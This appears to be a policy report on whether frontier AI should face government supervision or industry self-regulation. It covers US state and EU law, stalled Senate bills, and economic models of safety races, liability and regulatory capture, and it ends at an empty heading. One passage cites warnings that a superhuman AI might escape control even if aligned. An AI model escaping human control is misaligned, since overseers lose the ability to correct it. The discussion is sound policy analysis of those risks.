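# Government supervision or industry self-regulation of AI: the dispute over whether binding rules are needed

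## The dispute, the positions and the law as it stands

Developers, researchers and governments disagree about who should keep the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that Congress give the government authority to block the training or release of models. The same day two founders of its rival OpenAI argued for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. David Sacks, co-chair of President Donald Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would impose costs that large companies could absorb but startups could not. On 2 December VandeHei and Allen (2026) described the exchange in *AI leaders beg* and noted that no new laws had followed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first appeal for oversight.

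### Terms

A *frontier developer* is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. An *outside researcher* studies AI or its effects and does not work for one of these companies. Many frontier developers publish a *safety framework*, a policy that sets out which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. A *safeguard* is a measure taken during a model's development or use to stop it from causing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering, monitoring or restricting access.

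A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that a company can break without legal penalty. Safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but a legislature can set a penalty for breaking one, as California's has.

Under *self-regulation*, companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, alone or through an industry body. Under *supervised self-regulation*, an industry body or a private auditor writes or checks the rules, but answers to a government agency with power over it. Under *mandatory supervision*, developers have legal duties, and a public authority checks that they meet them and can punish breaches. An *embedded evaluator*, an outside examiner with lasting, employee-like access inside a developer, could work under any of these arrangements. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Amodei offered such access in September as a company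 promise. By the end of November, he was suggesting that Congress take it up. Someone who calls for independent evaluation could therefore have any of these arrangements in mind.

People also confuse pausing AI development with pacing it. A *pause* halts the training of more capable models until developers meet stated conditions. *Pacing* slows the growth of capability without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei asked for pacing in his September essay. He later suggested a 60- to 90-day wait before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, which is also pacing, although VandeHei and Allen call it a pause.

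Critics use two more terms to question the industry's motives. *Regulatory capture* happens when a regulated industry comes to shape the rules or the regulator in its own favour. *Forestalling* means adopting voluntary measures to reduce the demand for law. Critics can accuse a developer of capture when it asks for legislation and of forestalling when it offers promises instead, so the accusation alone proves little. Forestalling is easy to confuse with *federal preemption*, in which national law overrides state law.

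### Five positions

The least restrictive position is that AI needs no rules of its own. Its supporters mainly argue that rules would slow an industry on which economic growth and the rivalry with China depend. As president, Trump has come close to this position. Lau and colleagues quote his promise of 19 September 2026 that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, and he dismissed the safety warnings that month as a hoax. *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (The Week, 2026) reported that some Republicans oppose AI regulation on principle, but that a growing number, including the governors of Florida and Utah, are breaking with Trump.

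Without AI-specific rules, developers would still face general law, which can both press them to be careful and expose them to lawsuits for being careful. Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In the same month, four paying subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

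House Speaker Mike Johnson leans toward self-regulation. On 29 September, after a White House meeting with AI executives, he praised the industry's own statement of principles and did not commit Congress to any bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Defenders of self-regulation usually argue that developers understand their systems better than any agency does and can rewrite a policy faster than a legislature can amend a statute. When a reporter asked Trump why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, he replied that they are "outstanding people." But he and the executives signed an accord that day which acknowledged that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

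Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, describe exclusive self-regulation as somewhere between naïveté and hubris. They propose something close to supervised self-regulation. Every frontier model would need a government licence, but approved private auditors would examine the models, and a neutral technical agency would set the standards with help from industry, academics and civil society. They argue mainly that other sectors, such as finance and accounting, already offer working examples. If the government did not act within a fixed time after a company submitted its audit, the audit would count as approved, much as in American merger review. This would protect companies from endless delay, but an agency with too few staff would approve models by default.

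The licence puts Beier and MacCarthy close to the supporters of mandatory supervision, who want the government itself to set the standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, made that case in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, co-signed by Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and others. ARI (2026) and its co-signers argued that tech companies have repeatedly shown they cannot set their own safety rules, and that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow. They asked for binding standards and compulsory, independent audits. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, made a financial argument, saying that companies heading for the largest stock-market listings in history will be tempted to maximise the value of the listing. Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, reported that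 one of the so-called godfathers of AI wanted governments to approach the technology as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.

The strictest position is a pause on training more capable systems. Its supporters argue mainly that nobody yet knows how to make safeguards that would hold for such systems, so rules that let training continue would regulate the approach to a danger without preventing it. Their best-known ally in Congress is Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a ban on "artificial superintelligence". Such a ban would forbid one kind of system, possibly for good, and let companies train anything short of it, whereas a pause would stop the next step up, whatever it was, until developers had met the conditions for resuming. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also want to stop training new models entirely.

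### Three questions that people run together

The dispute is over whether advanced AI needs legally enforceable rules, who should write them and check compliance, and whether any rule short of a pause would be enough. People who agree that rules are needed can still disagree bitterly about who should write and check them, which is roughly what has happened in the Senate. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, says he shares the concern about AI safety and is working on a bill about catastrophic risk. He disagrees with the Democrats' bill largely over who would hold the power.

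Sacks's objection also belongs mainly to the second question. If he is right that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that favour large firms, the rules may need a different design or an exemption for small developers. That would not mean the large firms' models are safe. OpenAI's founders touched on the third question when they warned that something vastly beyond human understanding might escape control even if it were perfectly aligned, meaning that its makers had given it exactly the aims they intended. An audit confirming that a company had fully followed its safety framework would not resolve that worry.

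Both sides also misuse evidence in this way. A company's broken promise counts against self-regulation, but it doesn't show that a regulator would have done better. Regulatory capture in another industry is a reason to design an AI agency carefully, and perhaps to doubt government regulation altogether, but it doesn't change how dangerous AI is.

### State and European law

VandeHei and Allen's remark that no new laws had followed is true at the federal level, but states have passed laws of their own. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency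 Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act also protects employees who report dangers, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Among the five positions, the act is a kind of mandatory supervision, because its duties are legal and a public authority can punish breaches. But it lists the subjects a framework must address and lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable, so a developer that set itself a low standard and met it would comply.

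New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers above the same $500 million threshold will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within a shorter deadline of 72 hours. They can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois has gone further than both. Its SB 315 became law in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identified this as the first such requirement in any state. Beier and MacCarthy note that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the law.

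California addressed the question of who qualifies as an AI auditor in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Lau and colleagues describe them as state frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Together with the Illinois audit, they look like the beginnings of supervised self-regulation, with different legislatures enacting separate parts.

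The European Union's AI Act regulates AI companies more closely than California's SB 53 does. Since August 2025 providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" have had to evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that SB 53 does not give anyone.

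European lawmakers have delayed the Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or credit and AI inside regulated products. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay does not cover the duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which are a separate part of the Act.

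Beier and MacCarthy criticize the Act for basing its thresholds purely on computing power instead of actual risk. They are partly right, since the Act presumes a systemic risk once training passes 10²⁵ operations, and that number is only a rough guide to what a model can do. But computing power is not the only test, because the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users.

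### Congress

The United States has no federal statute of this kind, although legislators have drafted bills. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). ARI's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* explained that the bill would require developers of advanced AI to submit information to the Department of Energy and bar them from deploying their systems if they did not. The bill went to the Commerce Committee.

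Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements would increase with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a stronger bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which drew on a Reuters report, their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws.

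That last provision is a major reason agreement is hard. Obernolte's bill, too, would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. There is no federal statute yet, so state laws are the only binding American rules written for frontier developers, and preemption would cancel them in exchange for a text that nobody has finished. ARI and its co-signers asked Congress for minimum standards that states could add to. Beier and MacCarthy would have federal law displace state law only on threats such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, leaving consumer protection, local privacy rules and injury claims to the states.

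The most direct attempt to pass a law came on 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, when Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Under the bill, Roll Call reported, an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

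Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Cruz objected. Cruz said the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges." He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and he described AI development as a race with China.

The Senate never voted on the bill, so nobody knows whether it had a majority, and the objection does not show that the Senate rejected it on the merits. Warner said no member of either party he had spoken to thought the Senate should do nothing. Cruz complained that the process was rushed, and the bill did not yet have a number when Warner asked the Senate to pass it.

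The slower route had stalled as well. On the same morning, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat negotiating with him, considered their talks at a standstill. Cruz said any markup, the session in which a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait until the lame-duck weeks between the November election and the new Congress. Those weeks are now running out, and any bill not passed by the time the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse.

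The federal government exercises some control over AI even without a statute. Beier and MacCarthy complain that the administration already uses export controls to run a secretive, ad hoc licensing system. They say it used these controls as a "kill switch" in what they call the Mythos-Fable situation, named after two of Anthropic's models. They therefore want legislation partly to restrain the government. Sacks tends to leave that out when he talks about regulatory capture, as do the companies when they talk about danger.

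### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November, the day of the Anthropic and OpenAI appeals, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed the call. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

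The compact is still a proposal. Even if signed, it would bind developers only where governments wrote its terms into their own law. A parliamentary committee called in September for a British AI bill, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes sense if the main fear is that companies would move to the most lenient country, but it leaves British law unchanged while the talks last.

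### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Whether AI needs binding rules depends partly on incentives. Economists can use models to work out when competing developers would spend too little on safety and when a regulator would make things worse, but the results hold only for companies and regulators that behave as the models assume. Public statements and lobbying records show what developers ask for and whether they ask for the same thing in private. Staff and outside researchers can report what companies leave unpublished, but those who speak up are not a random sample, so surveys are needed to find out how common their views are.

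Companies' past conduct bears more directly on self-regulation. Audits of voluntary commitments can establish how often companies did what they promised, and the incidents and self-imposed halts of 2026 show what developers did when safeguards failed. Other industries have regulated themselves for much longer, with and without government oversight, though none of them sold a product that changed this fast. The best evidence on who should write and enforce the rules would be the measured effects of binding AI laws, but most of those laws are less than a year old or not yet in force.

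Whether a pause is needed is harder to test than any of this, because the answer depends on how safeguards would perform on systems nobody has built.

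## What economic theory predicts about unregulated developers and about regulators

Economists usually begin the case for safety rules with *external harm*, meaning harm that falls on people other than those who caused it. Suppose a developer's model has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident that would cost society $50 billion, and a safety measure would cut that chance to 1 percent. The measure is worth 1 percent of $50 billion, or $500 million, to society. Now suppose the developer would go bankrupt after losing $10 billion, leaving the victims to bear the other $40 billion. The measure is then worth only $100 million to the developer. If it costs $300 million, a developer that cares only about profit will reject it, even though it would leave society $200 million better off.

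The developer in this example knows the odds exactly, so better information would not change its decision. Managers who cared about the victims might buy the measure anyway, but they would spend $0.2 billion more than it was worth to their shareholders.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same problem for AI, and adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is nonconsensual sexual imagery made with AI, where victims suffer psychological and social harm that the developer doesn't have to take into account.

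### Lawsuits or safety rules

A government can respond to external harm through liability, which lets victims sue afterwards, or through regulation, which requires safety measures in advance. Shavell (1984) compared the two in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* and concluded that neither is always better and that using both is generally best.

The working-paper version, Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, sets out the reasoning in full. A firm spends an amount *x* on care, and the more it spends, the lower the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The socially optimal *x* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under liability, the firm minimises a smaller sum, *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is everything the firm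 owns. The opening example had *q* = 1, *h* = $50 billion and *y* = $10 billion. If victims had only a 50% chance of tracing the harm and suing, the safety measure would be worth $0.05 billion to the developer.

Regulation avoids both problems, because the firm must take the required care regardless of its assets or whether anyone would sue. But the regulator in Shavell's model does not know how much harm each firm could do, so the best it can do is set a single standard suited to a firm of average danger. Safer firms then spend too much on care, and more dangerous firms spend too little.

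In Shavell's example, each firm could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The best uniform standard, used alone, requires every firm to spend $86.12 on care.

| Assets of each firm | Chance of being sued | Better tool if only one is used | Best standard if both are used |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

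In the top two rows, combining the standard with liability works better than using either alone. The regulator can set a lower standard because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. In the bottom row, that threat is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, so liability adds nothing.

Shavell (1983) also noted in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that liability can cost less to administer than regulation, because courts act only when someone has been harmed, whereas a regulator has to check even firms that would never have hurt anybody.

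A frontier AI developer knows its own models better than an agency does, which favours liability. But a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer owns, and investigators might struggle to trace some harms to a particular model, both of which favour regulation. Shavell put nuclear accidents and the mass use of drugs with harmful side effects in the same category. A uniform standard may also be less of a problem here, since an agency could study each of the few frontier developers. So the theory supports binding rules for rare, enormous accidents, with liability kept alongside them. For a chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice, lawsuits might be enough. Someone who thinks AI catastrophes are practically impossible can accept Shavell's reasoning and still see little need for a special AI law.

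Rules set in advance do not necessarily slow an industry down. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that because courts make mistakes, firms that cannot predict whether they will lose a lawsuit may avoid useful activity altogether. A safety standard can then encourage innovation if firms that meet it face lower penalties or, in some situations, no lawsuits at all. However, full protection from lawsuits would remove the pressure that leads Shavell's more dangerous firms to exceed the minimum standard. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that the best form of regulation depends on how large the potential harm is compared with the technology's benefits.

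### A race in which everyone shares the danger

In the opening example, the developer underspends because other people bear most of the loss. Developers who fear losing a race might also cut corners on a danger that would ruin them too. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the standard model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's victory. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with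 *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the difference between them the lead. If the leading team chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can win only by setting its own safety below *s* − lead. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under *s* − lead, so that is what winning is worth to it. If it stands back, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the trailing team. Undercutting the leader therefore does not pay as long as

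*s* − lead ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ lead/*e*.

The leader picks the highest safety level that gives its rival no reason to undercut it, so *s* = lead/*e*, capped at 1. This matches the formula Armstrong and his co-authors give.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. The trailing team would then get 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by standing back and no more than 0.3 by undercutting the leader on safety, so it stands back.

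In this version, more competitors raise the risk of disaster because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives an average disaster risk of two-thirds with two teams and five-sixths with five. The risk is also higher when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. If two teams know neither, it falls from two-thirds to one-half. A leader who can see a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead, while teams without this information choose an intermediate level of safety.

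These results depend heavily on a few assumptions. The model assumes that the winner takes everything and that each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can respond to a rival's restraint. It also assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit. If it reduced speed by half a unit, a lead of 0.2 would protect the leader as well as a lead of 0.4 does in the original model, and safety at full enmity would double to 0.4. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators.

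*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the threat of a shared catastrophe, however large, can fail to stop competitors from racing. Uncertainty normally makes waiting valuable, but when the winner gains a large advantage, a competitor who waits risks losing it.

### Whether the market rewards safety

The main counterargument is that safety helps a developer compete. A bank that wants a model for its customer accounts will avoid a supplier known for accidents, and researchers who worry about AI may refuse to work for a company they consider careless. If one developer gains customers and staff by being safer, its rivals have to follow. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In the race model, safety would then slow a developer down less, or even speed it up.

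Tsoy (2026) formalises part of this argument in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. Tsoy considers a provider that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, so both the provider and the agencies can gain by paying for more safety training. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a safer agency has lower costs and takes business from its rivals.

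The result is less encouraging for the provider, here the frontier developer. It may spend too little on safety because it bargains with the agencies over fees and does not capture the full benefit of a safer model. Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum for safety raises investment, although a strict one reduces profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, which is reasonable because customers can learn which products are unreliable from small, frequent errors, but not from an accident that has never happened. After a large enough accident, the company may have no later sales to protect. Its reputational loss also can't exceed what the company is worth, like the $10 billion limit in the opening example. Market rewards are therefore a decent reason to expect developers to fix embarrassing chatbots, but a much weaker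 reason to expect them to spend enough on preventing disasters.

### Races in which rivals can respond to each other

Each team in Armstrong's model makes one choice and cannot change it. Real developers can watch each other and change course, which may let them hold back without a government. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and while the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

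If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing is the only stable outcome of the two in the model, so the leader pauses until safety or its rival catches up. In between, both outcomes are possible, so one pair of firms could race while an identical pair paces, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

Fudenberg and Koh's formulas can be used to calculate how much danger profit-seeking firms would accept. Suppose that racing side by side would raise both firms' profits by 20 percent a year, and that safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. If the firms paced themselves to match it, they would give up half of that growth, or 10 percentage points a year. Pacing forever would be more profitable than racing forever only if racing carried an effective disaster risk of at least 10 percent a year. At 5 percent, the firms would prefer to race, though most of the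 public would probably find that risk unacceptable. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own profits and note that firms that cared about wider losses would slow down more readily.

Their results also depend on what rivals can see. A firm that can develop new capabilities unnoticed for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. An earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), adds trust. It models firms that cannot restart once they stop, each unsure whether its rival would ever stop. With little trust, both race until disaster strikes, while with a lot of trust, two rational firms almost always stop. At intermediate levels, better monitoring can at first backfire because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, but it helps again once detection is fast enough.

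These papers and Armstrong's seem to disagree about transparency because they assume different uses for it. In the older model, the leader uses information about capability only to judge how close the rival is. In the newer ones, firms can also use it to respond to a rival's restraint with their own. The newer assumption seems closer to the present industry, whose leaders have said publicly that they would slow down if their rivals did. It supports rules that require companies to disclose unreleased capabilities, and an embedded evaluator who could report them quickly. A safety framework that doesn't disclose how capable the company's internal models are would help much less.

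Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that three racing labs would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The paper estimates that a common limit on the share of computing power each lab puts into capability research would lengthen this period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 percent.

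Gan separates two reasons for racing. Each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and each wants to win the commercial prize. If a month's delay reduces a lab's payoff by 0.25 percent, the delay must reduce the industry's total hazard by three times as much, 0.75 percentage points, before the lab finds it worthwhile. At the speed Gan assumes, an extra month would reduce the hazard by 8.3 points, yet the labs still do not wait, so the desire to beat rivals must explain the rest of the racing. That conclusion depends on the assumed speed, because Gan sets the strength of the competition so that racing labs put half of their computing power into research.

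Gan finds that if one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule for every lab. Gan also finds that audits of safety measures do not remove the reward for speed. Even if every lab had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the risk in a race would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September, which sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race.

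The labs could in principle agree on a limit among themselves. But it would work only if every lab joined and stayed in, and the subscribers' antitrust lawsuit shows that private coordination carries legal risk. A government limit would deal with both problems if the government had authority over all the labs that mattered.

### Going slowly when harm is irreversible

Even a developer with no rivals might move too fast if society could not undo the damage. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy that can switch to a new technology one sector at a time. If the technology turns out to be harmful, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will occur.

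In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will happen, after 20 years on average if it does. Twenty years without one would lower the estimated chance to about 8 percent, and forty years to about 3 percent. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not return to the old one, and the damage in each would be between one and five times its output. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where it could do the least damage, and speed up later. When the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years.

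If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A better technology should apparently spread more slowly, because it does more damage when it goes wrong and because fast growth makes the loss from a short delay small compared with the long-run gains. The published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), makes clear that this holds only if the potential damage is large.

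Private firms in the model adopt the technology too fast because they count only their own losses. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media company. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct both mistakes, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the damage in each. With less knowledge, it could bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk had fallen enough.

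The 40-year figure assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, so it should not be read as a recommended delay for AI. If people learn mainly by using the technology, waiting teaches them less, and the case for trying it early in a few sectors is stronger. The model is also about the use of AI across the economy. It offers little guidance on whether to train the next AI system, which could be dangerous before any sector adopts it.

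### Why regulators may do badly

Stigler (1971) saw government as a source of favours that industries compete to obtain, rather than as a remedy for private mistakes. He argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. This idea is now called regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

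Suppose a rule would raise prices, moving $1 billion a year from 100 million customers to five companies. Each customer would lose $10 a year, too little to be worth writing to a senator about, while each company would gain $200 million and could afford many lobbyists. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson's point that small, compact groups find it easier to organise than large, scattered ones.

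Frontier AI has the structure that Stigler worried about, with a few rich companies on one side and the general public on the other. But his theory also weakens the case for having no rules, because a compact industry that can obtain a rule it likes can often block one it dislikes. The industry may therefore be just as responsible for the absence of a law as for a law that favours it. Capture also does not make every rule harmful. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) concludes that regulation is only sometimes worse than the problem it was meant to solve.

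Large companies can benefit from a rule without corrupting anyone, because part of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose an audit, a safety plan and the staff to manage them cost $20 million a year whatever the company's size. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, 4 percent for one with $500 million and 40 percent for a startup with $50 million. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture relies on this difference. Real compliance costs could be much lower, and some rise with the size of the company, but it is hard to dispute that fixed costs burden small companies more. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives American drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms as examples of rules that may do good overall and still favour large firms.

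The usual answer is to exempt small companies, as the state laws do with their strictest duties. In Shavell's model, however, liability does the least to restrain companies with the least to lose. A startup with $100 million in assets would gain only $1 million from the safety measure in the opening example, compared with $100 million for the larger developer. The exemption makes sense if small companies cannot build dangerous models, but otherwise it leaves out the developers with the least reason of their own to be careful. A threshold based on what a model can do would fit the danger better than one based on revenue, though it would be harder to administer.

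Barriers to entry complicate the argument for both sides. In most versions of the race models, fewer competitors mean less danger, so a rule that kept newcomers out could make the race safer while making the market less competitive. Those models leave out higher prices and the surviving firms' greater political power, which a sensible legislator would have to consider.

A regulator that nobody has captured can still make mistakes because it lacks information. Suppose there are five developers, and an agency orders all of them to buy the $0.3 billion measure. The measure prevents $0.5 billion of expected harm at each of two developers, as before, but only $0.05 billion at each of the other three, whose systems are much safer. The order costs $1.5 billion and prevents $1.15 billion of expected harm, so it leaves society $0.35 billion worse off. If the agency could tell the two groups apart,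 it would order only the two more dangerous developers to buy the measure, and society would gain $0.4 billion.

This is the strongest economic argument for independent audits and reporting duties, because they give the regulator the knowledge that Shavell assumed it lacked. It also explains why a detailed technical standard can be a poor choice in a field that changes every few months, since even one that suited every developer when the agency wrote it may be out of date for all of them a year later.

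### Voluntary measures as a way to forestall law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, developed the economic theory of how companies forestall regulation. They assume that citizens must spend time and money to get a law passed, so companies can prevent one by improving their conduct until a law would no longer be worth the effort.

Suppose a law would prevent $100 million of harm, and campaigning for it would cost citizens $30 million. They would campaign, because they would gain $70 million overall. If companies voluntarily prevented slightly more than $70 million of the harm, the law would prevent less than $30 million more, so citizens would not campaign. If campaigning cost $80 million, companies would need to prevent only slightly more than $20 million of the harm to deter a campaign.

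Companies that forestall regulation do just enough to escape it, as critics say. But when the public can organise easily, citizens end up about as well off as if they had campaigned and won, without the expense of a campaign. Forestalling does more damage when the public finds it hard to organise, because companies can then avoid regulation by making small concessions. It also fails when a partial safeguard is nearly useless. Preventing 70 percent of a chemical plant's pollution does most of the good, but locking seven of ten doors will not keep a burglar out. Some AI safeguards may likewise give little protection unless they are complete.

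Maxwell and his co-authors tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a stronger threat led firms to release less. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* found in experiments that modest voluntary programmes reduced the demand for stricter law.

If AI developers behave in the same way, some of their voluntary safety work depends on the threat of legislation. If Congress overrode state AI laws without replacing them, it would then weaken the voluntary measures too, because companies would have less legislation to forestall. People who prefer self-regulation therefore have a reason to keep the threat of law credible, even if they hope no law passes.

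### How far models can settle the dispute

Researchers can use a model to prove that one thing follows from another, which is useful when people argue from intuition. Armstrong's team showed that the threat of a shared disaster does not by itself make racing teams careful, and Fudenberg and Koh showed that rivalry does not always rule out restraint. Neither result measures how much enmity there is between Anthropic and OpenAI, or how large the risk of disaster is.

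Even the claim that slower is safer depends on such facts. In Gan's main case, delay helps because safety researchers use the extra months to learn things that protect every later model. But Gan also shows that delay can increase the risk if the danger comes only from a powerful system's existence and extra time does not make that system safer quickly enough. Going through the dangerous period more slowly then adds months of exposure. Which case applies depends on how fast safety research progresses, which cannot be worked out mathematically.

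The 18 months and the 75 percent also come from outside Gan's model. They are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrations. If the transition takes less than about 13 months at full speed, the model cannot reproduce the assumed racing behaviour. Gan's paper therefore gives a good reason to prefer a common rule to one lab's restraint, but it is a poor basis for predicting that the rule would cut the risk to 4.1 percent.

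People may also behave differently from the players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human participants' choices in a short race were related to their position, their opponent's behaviour and what happened in the first round. These findings came from exploratory analysis and need replication before anyone relies on them. The participants also risked only their own rewards, whereas a developer's mistake could hurt millions of people outside the race.

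## What developers say and what they lobby for

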